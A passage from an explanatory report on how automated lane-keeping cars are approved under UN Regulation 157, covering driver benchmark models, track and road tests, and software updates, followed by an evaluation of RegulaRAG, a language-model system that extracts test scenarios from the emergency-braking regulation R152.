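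The test is still weak evidence for the FSM. The FSM's developers ran the comparison themselves, and a data set without accidents can't show whether a model wrongly calls a collision preventable, which is the error an overcautious model would make. The developers say they did not calibrate the parameters because the sample is small.

The versions they tested also differ from those now in the regulation. Their model 1 driver notices a cut-in only after the other car has moved 0.72 metres beyond the wandering zone. In the 01 series, that distance is the car's sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 seconds, which gives 0.72 metres only at 1.8 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, their driver takes 1.44 seconds instead of 0.4 to notice the cut-in after the car leaves the zone, which may explain some of the nine errors. Their FSM uses a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s², but the regulation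 uses 4. In the 60 and 30 km/h example, their version starts to react at 58 metres and the regulation's at 46.

### The models against near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, used more dangerous situations. Their data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. An earlier project and then this team narrowed 685 events down to 38 near-crashes in which a slower car cut in and the driver avoided it by braking. They left out cases where the driver steered away, because neither model can steer, and cases where the driver was distracted.

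For each event, the team reconstructed the movements of both cars from video. They then removed the human driver's braking, so that the car kept a constant speed, and used each model to determine when it would brake. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 (FSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
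| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Model 1 crashed in three events that the human drivers had survived, and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. People react faster to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts, but model 1 uses the same delay for both. In three of the four events where model 1 did not brake, the two-second ceiling kept it from braking. The time to collision was still above two seconds when the delay ended, and it kept rising because the other car was speeding up.

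The FSM avoided every collision, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did. In one, it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that the FSM may be too careful. They recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car will enter the lane.

This comparison favours the human drivers, because an event counts as a near-crash only if the driver avoided a collision. Drivers who reacted half a second later may have crashed, which would exclude them from the sample. Model 1's three collisions in 24 dangerous events therefore do not prove that it is worse than a typical driver, but they are evidence against it as a model of a competent and careful one, particularly as the drivers in the sample were young, with two-thirds under 35.

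The two models' mistakes also have different consequences. If model 1 wrongly classifies a collision as unpreventable, an authority may approve a car that crashes where a person would not. If the FSM wrongly classifies one as preventable, the manufacturer has to meet a standard that no human meets. Olleja and colleagues describe how this second mistake could happen. A car wobbles slightly in its lane and, a second or two later, swerves across. The FSM avoids the collision because it has already slowed down in response to the wobble, which a careful person would have ignored. They call such a standard unnecessarily strict. It is, if the aim is to match a human driver, but a government could reasonably require more of a machine that monitors the road continuously.

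### Who chose the numbers

The phrase "competent and careful" became computable because other fields could supply the missing numbers. Mechanics gives the distance once the delay and the braking force are known, and engineers could measure the delay by observing drivers. Mattas and colleagues report that model 1's developers estimated its values from extensive observations, and that the 0.375 metres come from real traffic data. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values, and refer to a safety framework by JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association, for the background.

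Observed drivers vary, however, and someone has to decide which of them count as competent and careful. If the delay were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, model 1's driver would need 14.5 metres instead of 16.5 in the 60 and 30 km/h example. Manufacturers would then be answerable for collisions at distances between those two figures. No measurement can determine whether they should be, because that depends on how much risk a government is willing to accept on behalf of other road users.

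The JRC first tried to answer this question for automated vehicles in general. In slides from 2020, Ciuffo, one of the FSM's developers, quoted the "foreseeable and preventable" requirement, asked how to assess it, and proposed a definition based on an "attentive human driver" with a limited number of input parameters. The Commission then brought the idea into the negotiations on R157, where the industry objected.

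The United Nations document list for 2021 records the exchange. On 16 April, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA submitted observations on the Commission's "alternative approach". The Commission and the JRC replied with *Alternative assessment of ALKS performance* (2021), which addressed OICA's comments on additional scenarios and on grading scenarios by how critical they are. On 30 June they submitted a further paper on the FSM. On 8 July the associations filed "Concerns with proposed ALKS performance model" and another paper on feasible decelerations, so the braking values were presumably part of the dispute.

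Grading scenarios by difficulty matters because a test authority that picks only easy cut-ins learns little. Model 1 and the formula grade poorly because their drivers wait until the last moment, which makes even simple cases look dangerous. With the FSM, Mattas and colleagues class a cut-in as difficult if CFS rises above 0.9 and as easy if PFS stays below 0.85. These thresholds are again choices, and a manufacturer whose car has to pass the difficult cases has an interest in where they are set.

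In September 2021, the British expert told the working party GRVA that the group had introduced a new performance model "for reference", according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 adopted the 01 series in June 2022 with both models in the annex. In practice, the governments left whoever prepares the simulations to choose between a driver who reacts late and one who reacts early. For a manufacturer whose car has crashed in a simulated cut-in, model 1 will usually be more convenient, and Annex 3 does not require the manufacturer to try the other.

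## How an authority approves a car under R157

A manufacturer can run the cut-in formula and the driver models on its own computers, but it needs approval from an authority to sell the car. The authority audits the manufacturer's documents and safety processes (Annex 4 of R157), has the car tested on a closed track (Annex 5) and has it driven in ordinary traffic (Annex 6). This section describes the procedure in the 01 series of the United Nations text.

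### The audit

The manufacturer prepares its documents in three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A longer package explains what the system does, its operational design domain (the declared conditions in which it is meant to work) and its safety concept (the measures that keep the car safe when a part fails or conditions around it cause the system to make errors). The manufacturer keeps the third part, which contains the hazard analysis and validation results, but the authority may inspect it, for example at the company's engineering offices.

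In the hazard analysis, engineers work forward from a problem to its effects and back from a collision to its possible causes. If low sun blinds a camera, for example, they ask which vehicles the system would miss, whether the radar would still detect them, and when the car should prompt the driver to take over. Starting from a collision with a stopped truck, they look for every weakness in the design that could have caused it, which may include the camera's sensitivity to low sun.

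The authority spot-checks selected hazards rather than repeating this analysis. It checks whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the car contains the promised safeguards. It also simulates a fault in at least one unit and compares the car's reaction with the documents. R157 rules out checking several simultaneous faults this way, so the authority depends on the manufacturer's analysis for those.

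The audit also covers the safety management system, the manufacturer's processes for controlling safety from design to retirement. The manufacturer must show that it monitors crashes after the car goes on sale, reports critical incidents to the authority, audits itself regularly and holds its suppliers to similar standards. The auditors must know two industry standards, one on electronic failures and one on hazards that arise when nothing has failed. UN Regulation No. 185 later gave a larger role to the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

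Manufacturers may use simulation to support the audit, especially for situations that are hard to stage, if they show that its results agree with physical tests. But simulation "shall not be a substitute for physical tests" under Annexes 5 and 6, so the car must still face a real cut-in on the track, however many the manufacturer has simulated.

### The track tests

Annex 5 lists eight kinds of test, which the technical service performs or witnesses:

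| Test | What the car must do | Some details in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Stay stably in its lane | At least 5 minutes for a 60 km/h system, with a car ahead that swerves |
| Blocked lane | Stop before an obstacle | Stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, also on a curve |
| Following | Keep its distance and avoid a braking vehicle | The vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
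| Cut-in | Avoid a collision, up to a certain severity | The other vehicle holds its speed, accelerates or brakes |
| Cut-out | Avoid an obstacle that the car ahead was hiding | Car, motorcycle, pedestrian or blocked lane |
| Field of view | Detect road users at the declared range | Motorcycle and pedestrian at the far edge of the next lane |
| Lane change | Change lanes only when there is room | Only for systems that can change lanes |
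| Passable object | Not brake harder than 5 m/s² | A manhole lid or a small branch |

The last test guards against a car that does well in the others by braking hard for everything. Such a car would rarely hit an obstacle, but drivers behind it might not stop in time.

In the field-of-view test, the manufacturer declares how far ahead its sensors can detect a road user, and the technical service checks that they can. The declared range must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h and 150 metres for one that reaches 130 km/h. R157 bases these figures on braking at 5 m/s². From 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), stopping at that rate takes 36.1² / (2 × 5), or about 130 metres. The remaining 20 metres give the system roughly half a second to react.

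### Who chooses the speeds and gaps

Annex 5 sets few pass criteria of its own. Testers derive them "solely from the technical requirements" in the main text. Those requirements are worded to yield a result "for any combination of parameters in which the system is designed to work". The authority chooses the parameters for each test, such as the car's speed, the type and position of the target and the curve of the lane, and must record them so that someone else can repeat the test. It may also add tests.

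The manufacturer therefore knows the rule in advance but may not know which cases will be tested. If it knew the only cut-in test would be at 60 and 30 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, it could tune the software for that case and neglect the rest. If any cut-in above the threshold may be tested, the safest way to pass is to build a system that handles all of them. Volkswagen showed the risk of predictable tests when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised a standard emissions test.

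However, R157 does not require the authority to keep its choices secret, and the manufacturer retains some influence. The manufacturer agrees the car's load with the authority and may need to modify the car for the test, for instance by changing the map data so that the system treats a test track as a motorway. Such a change could in principle allow the software to detect that it is on a test track, which is presumably one reason the test report must include evidence of any influence on the results.

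The manufacturer also declares the operational design domain, and the track tests take place in conditions where the system can switch on. According to BMWBlog, BMW's system for the 7 Series did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. A narrow domain makes the tests easier to pass but the product less useful.

Within that domain, the authority must include "difficult" cases and cases with an unavoidable collision, if they exist. It decides how to classify them, and an appendix offers guidance based on the two driver models. Under model 1, a cut-in is avoidable if braking at less than 5 m/s² prevents the collision, difficult if preventing it takes harder braking, and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² is not enough.

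In the earlier example at 60 and 30 km/h, model 1's driver needs 16.5 metres with full braking, or 18.1 metres with the same delays and braking limited to 5 m/s². The difficult cases are those with a gap between these two distances. At that closing speed, the gap shrinks by 1.6 metres in a fifth of a second, so the test crew has to time the manoeuvre precisely.

The choice of model also affects how hard the track tests are. Under model 1's guidance, no case in which the car ahead brakes suddenly is difficult or unavoidable, because the guidance is based on a following distance of two seconds. An authority that relies on it could skip difficult braking tests without breaking the rule. Model 2's guidance has a difficult category for braking, which starts where its critical risk metric, CFS, reaches 0.5.

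### Hours on public roads

The road test begins only after the car has passed the track tests and the authority has assessed the risk to other people. The authority chooses the routes and times of day, and the routes must include situations that bring the system close to its limits. For a traffic-jam system, five operating hours in heavy congestion are enough. A system that also works in free-flowing traffic needs ten more hours there. Testing can also end after 16 hours if all mandatory situations have occurred.

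The required situations include other vehicles merging from a slip road and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. Testers also check that the system cannot be switched on in a town. Tunnels, roadworks and toll stations are only recommended. If a recommended situation does not occur, the manufacturer can supply its own test results or other documents instead.

Testers measure the gaps to other vehicles and the car's position in its lane. They assess compliance with traffic rules "at least qualitatively", and look for erratic behaviour such as braking for no reason. The road test can show that a system handles normal traffic badly, but it provides little evidence of how often the system crashes. After 15 hours without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one every five hours, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To assess the risk of rare accidents, the authority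 has to rely on the track tests and the audit.

### Where the text ran out

The audit is meant to establish that the system is free of "unreasonable risk". Annex 4 defines unreasonable risk as a level of risk "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". It gives no accident rate for such a vehicle and no source for one. When the annex describes what the manufacturer must demonstrate, it compares the system with manually driven vehicles and omits "competently and carefully".

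The difference could decide whether a system is approved. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers as a whole have ten crashes, careful drivers six, and the system eight. The system is safer than human drivers in general, but its risk is unreasonable under the definition. R157 does not explain how to resolve this, and the remaining risk counts as acceptable when the evidence satisfies the authority.

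Another gap is that R157 does not list national traffic rules, and the road test covers only a few of them, such as speed limits and the distance to the car ahead. The mandatory tests include at least three encounters with road signs that require a reaction, but a check that the car does not cross a solid line is only recommended.

France found one of the gaps before R157 took effect, and in September 2020 it asked the working party GRVA for an interpretation concerning emergency vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA agreed that the system should "in principle" detect approaching emergency vehicles as traffic rules require, and added that the term "approaching emergency vehicle" should be defined as soon as possible. A tester would need to know, for instance, whether an ambulance counts as approaching when it is 300 metres behind or on the opposite carriageway.

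By February 2021, the industry had held a workshop on the subject, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. The 01 series now requires the car to respond to emergency vehicles and includes rules for moving aside to let them through. Its definitions still don't cover an approaching emergency vehicle, and the road test is only recommended, not required, to include one. An authority can therefore approve a car that has not encountered an ambulance in the official tests, if the manufacturer's documents satisfy the authority.

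Britain has added a national review. Under a 2018 law, the government keeps a list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves, and the listing affects how owners insure them. VCA's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a page by the British approval authority, explains that cars with an R157 approval should qualify if the United Kingdom is part of their operational design domain. The agency still reviews each one for adequate evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated the system in Britain. It also checks for signs that the approval conflicts with its own interpretations of R157.

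The VCA describes the review as without prejudice to mutual recognition, and Britain does still accept the foreign approval. But a car that fails the review is not legally self-driving, and without that status the system is not worth buying. The review is a reasonable response to a regulation that refers to local law, though it brings back some of the country-by-country checking that the 1958 Agreement was meant to end. The VCA has had little chance to apply the review. In May 2026, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), the government's list, was still empty.

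### The first approval

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) granted the first R157 approval on 2 December 2021, for Drive Pilot in the Mercedes-Benz S-Class (Hübner, 2021, *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*). The KBA applied the original version of the regulation, and the 01 series took effect more than a year later. According to the KBA's *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*, the authority also helps write the international requirements it applies.

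Drive Pilot could take over in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h. According to the company's account in *Mercedes-Benz receives 'world's first internationally valid system approval' for conditionally automated driving* (Edwards, 2021), the approval made it possible to introduce the system in other countries if their laws allowed such systems. Each country also has to decide where drivers may use them and who is liable for a crash (*Germany clears Mercedes-Benz's hands-free drive system*). Germany had changed its road traffic law in 2017 to allow such systems. DW reported that Mercedes counted more than 13,000 kilometres of suitable German motorway.

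The public announcements gave the model, the speed limit and the regulation, but not which cut-ins the testers staged, how often they repeated them or how much room the car had to spare. R157 does not require the authority to publish these details. The test report goes to the authority, and the hazard analysis stays with the manufacturer. Outsiders therefore know that the KBA was satisfied, but they can do little to check whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

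At the end of 2024, the KBA allowed Drive Pilot to run at up to 95 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Under the 01 series, that speed requires a detection range of at least 82.5 metres instead of 46. BMW had entered the market by then. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced Personal Pilot L3, which also worked in the dark, at up to 60 km/h. Level 3 is the industry's term for a car that drives without supervision but may ask the driver to take over.

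Both companies have since withdrawn the option. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and BMW dropped its system with the 7 Series facelift in April 2026. BMW's system cost €6,000, needed expensive laser sensors and did not work at normal motorway speeds, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, heise reports. Carscoops suggests that regulation and liability also put the companies off.

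In November 2026, the chief technology officer of Mercedes acknowledged that the system had been of limited practical use. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手"判死刑"！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the revised EQS no longer has it either. Mercedes now plans to go straight to cars that need no driver on standby and to produce them after 2030. Until then, both companies are selling cheaper assistance systems that can steer and change lanes while the driver watches the road.

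The companies gave commercial reasons, which are not evidence that the approved cars were unsafe. But their retreat leaves few cars on the road from which to learn whether the assessment works. The two options were expensive and usable mainly in traffic jams, so they have probably produced far too little driving to compare the cars' crash rate with that of careful drivers.

### Software versions and updates

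Manufacturers can replace a car's software after the approval, so R157 ties each approval to a software identification number, the R157SWIN. The manufacturer assigns the number, and the approval form lists it along with how to read it from the car. If the car does not store the number, the manufacturer declares the individual software versions to the authority instead.

The car's data recorder must also identify the software version installed at the time of each event it logs, such as a request for the driver to take over or a collision. After a crash, an investigator can use this record to check whether the authority had approved that version.

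When the manufacturer reports a change to the approved type, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the authority expects no appreciable harm, it issues revised pages for the file, which R157 calls a revision.
- If the change calls for further inspections or tests, or alters information on the approval form, the authority issues an extension of the approval.
- If the authority decides that the change goes too far for either, the manufacturer needs a new approval.

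Because the R157SWIN is on the approval form, a new number appears to require at least an extension of the approval, even if the authority orders no new tests. The number should change if an update makes the car brake later when another vehicle cuts in, but not if it only affects the music player. Many updates are less clear-cut, and the manufacturer judges first whether they affect the approved functions. As a check on that judgement, R157 requires manufacturers to hold a separate approval for their update procedures under UN Regulation No. 156.

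Before the authority can treat a change to an automated driving system as a revision, it must be satisfied that "the foot controls still meet the requirements". The drafters presumably copied this condition from a regulation on pedals. It doesn't help the authority decide whether a new version of the driving software needs another track test.

National lists can add another step. The British government's specimen list, *Sample*, identifies each vehicle by its approval number, including the extension, so an update that leads to a new extension could also require a new entry. If a manufacturer wants to add automated driving to cars already on the road, the VCA asks how the manufacturer will get the owners' consent and tell owners to inform their insurers.

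### The six test questions

| Question | What R157 supplies | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the test examine? | A representative car, its documents and the manufacturer's processes | The authority selects hazards and functions to check |
| In which conditions? | Types of situation and of target | The manufacturer declares the operational design domain, and the authority sets speeds, gaps and routes |
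| What does it measure? | Collisions, distances, detection range and braking | A judgement on traffic rules and erratic behaviour |
| Which value passes? | The limits in the main text and, for other risks, a carefully driven manual car | The authority decides what risk that comparison allows |
| How many runs? | Hours on the road and minimum counts for a few situations | The number of repetitions on the track |
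| Who chooses and judges? | The authority, with the technical service running or witnessing the tests | The authority's own method of grading difficulty |

Two authorities could give different answers in the right-hand column and reach different decisions about the same car. The arrangements in Annex 5 apply "until such time that specific test provisions have been agreed", so the drafters apparently expected to narrow the authorities' freedom. Fixed values would make approvals more consistent but would also let manufacturers prepare for the exact cases in the test.

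## Language models that extract tests from regulations

UN Regulation No. 152 (R152) covers automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans. It leaves the authority far fewer choices than R157 does, because it specifies the test speeds, the point at which a test begins and the highest impact speed that still passes. An engineer can therefore write the tests directly from the text, but the work is slow, and misreading one row of a table puts a wrong number into the test plan. Several research groups have tried using large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written requests, to do this work.

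One such system is RegulaRAG, from the Technical University of Munich. *Think Inside the Chunk* (Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and compares it with five alternatives on R152. The earlier *GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) presents the same kind of extraction as one step in a toolchain for developing car software. R152 is close to the best case for this approach because it is full of numbers, and a model that cannot extract tests from such a regulation has little chance with a law that contains no numbers.

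### Why plain retrieval fails on a regulation

A language model that answers from memory often gets details wrong, particularly numbers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces these errors by giving the model passages from a document along with the question. In its basic form, a program cuts the document into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then turns the question into an embedding and gives the model the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

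Plain retrieval works when the answer sits in one passage that resembles the question. In *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the pedestrian test is spread across several paragraphs. Paragraph 5.2.2.2 requires the car to brake and refers to paragraph 6.6 for the test. Paragraph 6.6 describes the approach and refers to 6.3.2 for the dummy, and 6.3.2 refers to a separate ISO standard. The passing values are in a table in 5.2.2.4, the light and temperature conditions in 6.1, and the load in 6.2. A table of speeds shares few words with a request for pedestrian tests, so a plain retrieval system may fetch the paragraph and miss the table.

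Page breaks can also split tables. In the EU's printed version, the table for collisions between cars breaks after the row for 42 km/h. Conversion software turns it into two tables, and a retrieval program may fetch only one.

Amendments can be harder still, because they may be separate from the text they change. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/01* (2021) reprints R152 in an appendix and amends it through instructions in clause 6. R152 lets a manufacturer seek approval for braking in front of cars, pedestrians or both. Clause 6 replaces the words that create this option with "for all vehicles", which makes both compulsory. A program that fetched only the reprinted paragraph would miss this change.

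### From PDF to prompt

RegulaRAG deals with cross-references before it searches:

1. **Conversion.** A tool called MinerU converts the PDF into text. RegulaRAG then repairs broken lines and turns each paragraph number into a heading, so that "5.2.1.4" becomes a fixed label.
2. **Chunking.** It cuts the text into chunks and records which paragraphs each chunk contains and which others it mentions.
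3. **Tables.** It treats a phrase such as "the following table" as a reference to the tables that come next, which rejoins the halves of a split table.
4. **Reference graph.** It builds a network in which an arrow runs from each paragraph to every paragraph or table it mentions.
5. **Breadth-first expansion.** Starting from a chunk, it collects everything the chunk refers to, then everything those passages refer to, up to 50 items. From 5.2.2.2 it reaches 6.6 in the first round and 6.3.2 in the second.
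6. **Retrieval.** It compares the question with each chunk and its collected references together, and keeps the 30 best matches. A chunk can now match because of a table it points to.
7. **Reordering.** It removes duplicates and sorts the passages into the order of the regulation.
8. **Generation.** The language model receives the sorted text, a description of the task and one example test, and writes out the tests.

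The expansion uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so it takes little compute, and an engineer can see why the program included a passage. But it follows references in only one direction. In the Australian rule, the amendment in clause 6 mentions the reprinted paragraph 5.1.1.2, but that paragraph does not refer back to the amendment. An expansion that starts from the paragraph would miss the amendment, so somebody would have to merge the two texts first.

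### One test, from table row to output

For each closing speed, R152 limits the speed at which the test car may hit the target. These are some of the rows for a passenger car approaching a stationary one:

| Speed of the test car | Highest impact speed, laden | Highest impact speed, unladen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 42 km/h | 10 km/h | 0 |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |
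| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |

A zero means the car must not hit the target. A car tested at 60 km/h may hit the target at 35 km/h and still pass.

Zolfaghari and colleagues use the first row, for an unladen car, as their worked example. The output they expect from the model combines several parts of the regulation:

| Part of the expected output | Where R152 has it |
|---|---|
| The target is a saloon car | 6.3.1 |
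| A straight approach for at least 2 s before the test proper | 6.4.1 |
| A speed of 10 km/h | Table in 5.2.1.4 |
| A tolerance of +0/−2 km/h | 6.4.1, for tests at 20, 42 and 60 km/h |
| A start at a time to collision of at least 4 s | 6.4.1 |
| An unladen car | Table in 5.2.1.4, and 6.2.1 |
| The braking system reduces the speed to 0 km/h | Table in 5.2.1.4 |

At 10 km/h (2.78 metres per second), the test car travels 11.1 metres in four seconds. The straight approach adds 5.6 metres, so the car needs a run of at least 16.7 metres.

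This reference answer is itself wrong to describe both vehicles as saloons, because R152 requires only the target to be one. A technical service that followed this answer could not test a hatchback.

The mistake in the tolerance is subtler. R152 gives the tolerance for three speeds, the lowest being 20 km/h, and the experts also applied it at 10 km/h. The reference answer therefore allows a test at 9 km/h, but R152 requires the system to be active only from 10 km/h, so a collision at 9 km/h would not show a breach. R152 once had the same flaw in its pedestrian test, where the tolerance allowed a test at 19 km/h although the system must be active only from 20 km/h. The drafters later changed the tolerance at 20 km/h to +2/−0.

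The reference answer also leaves out the maximum sideways offset of 0.2 metres, the minimum light of 1,000 lux and the permitted temperatures. A tester could not run the test from this output alone.

### How the experiment scored the answers

The researchers built the reference list by writing a template for each type of target and filling in the speeds, loads and passing values from R152. The list has 59 scenarios, of which 24 have a stationary car, 15 a moving car and 20 a pedestrian.

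The researchers compared each generated scenario with the list using embeddings, which score the similarity of two texts up to a maximum of 1. The models usually reproduced the wording of the example, so a scenario with the wrong speed could still score 0.95. They therefore subtracted a penalty for wrong numbers and loads, and counted a scenario as correct if the result was at least 0.9.

The paper describes this penalty in two ways. In the text, each mistake lowers the score by 0.2, so a similarity of 0.95 drops to 0.75 and the scenario fails. The formula instead multiplies 0.2 by an overall measure of disagreement. If one number in six is wrong, that measure could be about 0.17, so the score would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92 and the scenario would pass despite the error.

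The scoring also allows numbers to differ by 5 per cent, so it treats 40 and 42 km/h as equal. But a laden car approaching at 40 km/h must avoid the collision, while one approaching at 42 km/h is allowed to hit the target at 10 km/h.

For each type of target, the researchers then calculated the F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong scenarios:

F1 = 2 × correct scenarios / (generated scenarios + reference scenarios)

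A system that correctly writes 15 of the 24 listed scenarios and nothing else has an F1 of 30 / 39, or 76.9 per cent. The final score, called the Meta-Score, is the mean of the F1 scores for the three types of target minus their standard deviation, to reward systems that do equally well on all three.

### What RegulaRAG gained

The researchers ran six systems with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.3. The table shows averages over the three language models. The mean F1 column is calculated from the scores in the paper.

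| System | What the language model receives | Mean F1 | Meta-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegulaRAG | Chunks with everything they refer to | 90.9 | 82.99 |
| No retrieval | Only the instructions and the example | 80.5 | 57.94 |
| Hybrid | Chunks found by keyword and by similarity | 78.7 | 56.71 |
| HippoRAG | Passages found through a graph that a language model builds | 76.8 | 55.75 |
| OpenAI-RAG | Chunks found with OpenAI's embeddings | 67.4 | 43.53 |
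| Plain retrieval | Chunks found by similarity | 50.6 | 8.88 |

Zolfaghari and colleagues report that RegulaRAG's Meta-Score is 43 per cent higher than the next-best system's. The Meta-Score heavily penalises uneven results, and in mean F1 the lead is 13 per cent. Plain retrieval has a Meta-Score of only 8.88 because it did well on the pedestrian task but scored zero on several others, so the figure should not be read as the percentage of tests it got right.

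The second-best system was not given the text of the regulation. Its result shows that the models had either memorised much of R152 or could guess the rest from the example, since most of the speeds rise in steps of five. Four systems that retrieved passages did worse on average, perhaps because a model that receives half a table may stick to that half instead of continuing the pattern.

The results for each type of target make the role of the regulation clearer. For moving cars and pedestrians, RegulaRAG and the system without any text have identical scores under all three language models, to the second decimal. The whole difference comes from the stationary car:

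| Stationary-car tests, F1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-chat | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegulaRAG | 76.9 | 85.7 | 76.9 |
| No retrieval | 22.2 | 73.7 | 50.0 |

RegulaRAG therefore helped with only 24 of the 59 scenarios, though it helped substantially with those, at least with GPT-4o and Llama. But a score of 76.9 is equivalent to finding 15 of the 24 scenarios and adding nothing wrong. A test plan that lacks nine of 24 tests is not ready for use, even though R152 contains every number in it.

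The researchers also used the stationary-car scenarios to tune the system. They tried 35 combinations of chunk size and number of chunks with GPT-4o, and kept one that scored well. They gave the other retrieval systems the same number of chunks but did not tune each of them separately. This difference in tuning probably explains some of the system's lead.

None of the six systems gave the model the whole of R152, which would have been a more obvious comparison, as the regulation is only a little over 20 pages long. Zolfaghari and colleagues object that long inputs are expensive, that models overlook material in the middle of them, and that car companies' documents are often confidential. The last objection does not apply to a public regulation. RegulaRAG used 14,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) per query, so it may already have been giving the model much of the text. Without this comparison,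 it is hard to tell whether the reference graph helped or whether the model just needed the whole table.

### Eight regulations at once

A retrieval system should be more useful when the source is too long to read at once, so the researchers added seven other UN regulations, on subjects such as steering, brakes and cybersecurity, and repeated the test with GPT-4o. RegulaRAG's F1 fell as low as 82.35 per cent, while HippoRAG's stayed between 97 and 100 per cent.

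These scores match the pedestrian tests, the easiest of the three types. A system that finds 14 of the 20 pedestrian scenarios and adds no incorrect ones scores exactly 82.35, while HippoRAG scored only 62.9 on stationary cars with the same model. So the experiment probably shows how the two systems handle extra documents on an easy task.

HippoRAG used far more tokens than RegulaRAG, nearly 500,000 for the eight regulations, and ran for over 200 seconds, compared with less than a minute for RegulaRAG. This matters less for a manufacturer than it would for a chatbot with millions of users, because a manufacturer extracts the tests from a regulation once and may then spend weeks on a test track. At the price the paper quotes for DeepSeek-chat, 14 cents per million input tokens, half a million tokens cost seven cents. Saving that money isn't worth the risk of losing six tests.

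### The mistakes, and how far to trust the scores

Zolfaghari and colleagues inspected the output by hand and found two recurring mistakes. Models wrote speeds that were not in the regulation, and they confused laden with unladen cars. RegulaRAG reduces both by supplying the right table, but a model may still misread the table it is given. The researchers leave that problem to later work.

The second mistake, mixing up the two loads, would lead the technical service to load the car wrongly. But in the stationary-car table, it would make the passing value wrong only at 42 km/h, the one speed at which the two loads have different limits.

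Both mistakes are hard to spot by reading, because the sentences around the wrong number are correct. A reviewer has to compare every figure with the regulation, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save.

The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The same experts built the reference list and judged the quality of the output, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The language models were also old by the time the paper appeared (the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024), and newer models may well read the tables better. Repeating the experiment with newer models would require a new reference list, however, because the current one is public and they may have been trained on it.

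### The interpretation inside the reference list

The 59 scenarios correspond to the rows of R152's performance tables. But those tables state what the braking system must be able to do. The tests that a technical service must carry out are in section 6, and there are far fewer of them:

| Target | Test speeds that section 6 names | Required tests, with two loads | Scenarios in the reference list |
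|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 20, 42 and 60 km/h | 6 | 24 |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 30 and 60 km/h | 4 | 15 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 20, 30 and 60 km/h | 6 | 20 |
| Total | | 16 | 59 |

R152 says that the technical service "may" test other speeds, but the instructions to the language models say that it is "strictly required to test any speed". For pedestrians, the instructions also tell the model to "disregard speeds mentioned in the context", meaning the regulation. For stationary cars, a model that followed the regulation instead of the instructions, and correctly listed the six tests that R152 requires, would have scored 40 per cent.

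There is a case for the longer list, because the car must meet the limits at every speed in the tables and the manufacturer doesn't know which extra speeds the technical service will pick. A careful manufacturer would therefore test them all. In 2022 the European Commission proposed clarifying the sentence about other speeds to say that the technical service may test at any speed within the range, according to GlobalAutoRegs, though other proposals later replaced this one.

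The 59 scenarios are incomplete even as a list of what the car must be able to do, because the duty also applies at speeds between the table's rows. The original text gives no limit for 53 km/h, for example, while the current text uses the limit for the next row up, 55 km/h. For moving cars, the table gives only the difference in speed, so somebody has to choose the actual speeds. A difference of 30 km/h could mean 50 and 20 km/h or 40 and 10 km/h.

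The law doesn't specify how many of the possible tests to run, so the researchers decided this themselves when they wrote the reference list. Their choice was reasonable, but they put it into the answer key and the prompts, where it looks like part of the regulation. A high score therefore shows that a system's output matches the researchers' judgment.

The list is also specific to one version of the text. The Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reprints R152 with amendments up to January 2026. That version adds tests with a cyclist, merges the columns for stationary and moving cars, and lowers the middle speed at which a fully loaded car must avoid the collision from 42 to 40 km/h.

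It also specifies how many times to run a test, which the original did not. The car must succeed in two runs of each scenario, with a third allowed if one of the first two fails. A system that brakes well enough in 90 per cent of runs would pass any one scenario about 97 per cent of the time, although R152 also limits the number of failed runs. The worked example in the RegulaRAG paper omits the number of runs.

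Extracting tests from R157 would require choosing test values far more often, because the authority picks the speeds and gaps. A language model asked for "all" cut-in tests would have to invent those values.

### From prose to code that runs

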